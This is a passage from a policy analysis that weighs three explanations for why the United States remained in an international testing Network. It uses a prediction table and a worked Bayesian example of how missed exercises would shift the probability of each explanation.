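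The third possibility is that the United States stayed because membership requires so little of it. It can attend a meeting or skip an exercise without penalty. But Washington was also willing to leave bodies that cost it little, since the January list included the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The light obligations may partly explain why it stayed in the Network, but officials must also have seen some use in it, or at least had no objection to its new aims.

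These explanations lead to different predictions about what the United States will do next.

| Event | If Washington values the work | If it fears incidents | If membership is merely cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new exercise requires ten engineers from each member | It sends them | It sends them while the alarm lasts | It stays a member but sends nobody |
| A year passes without a serious incident | It keeps contributing | It contributes less | It continues to do little |
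| Members have to pay a substantial annual fee | It pays | It pays if the danger seems near | It leaves |

The list of participants in another exercise would be especially informative. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Washington values joint testing and that it stays only because membership demands little. Suppose also that a government that valued the work would miss 20% of exercises, and one that stayed only because membership demanded little would miss 80%. The American absence in July 2025 would then reduce the probability that Washington values the work from 50% to 20%. If the reorganisation gave even a government that valued the work a 50% chance of missing that exercise, the probability would fall only to 38%. From 38%, a second absence without a reorganisation would lower it to about 14%, while taking part would raise it to 71%. The timing would also matter, because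 American engineers who took part a month after a major incident might have come out of fear.
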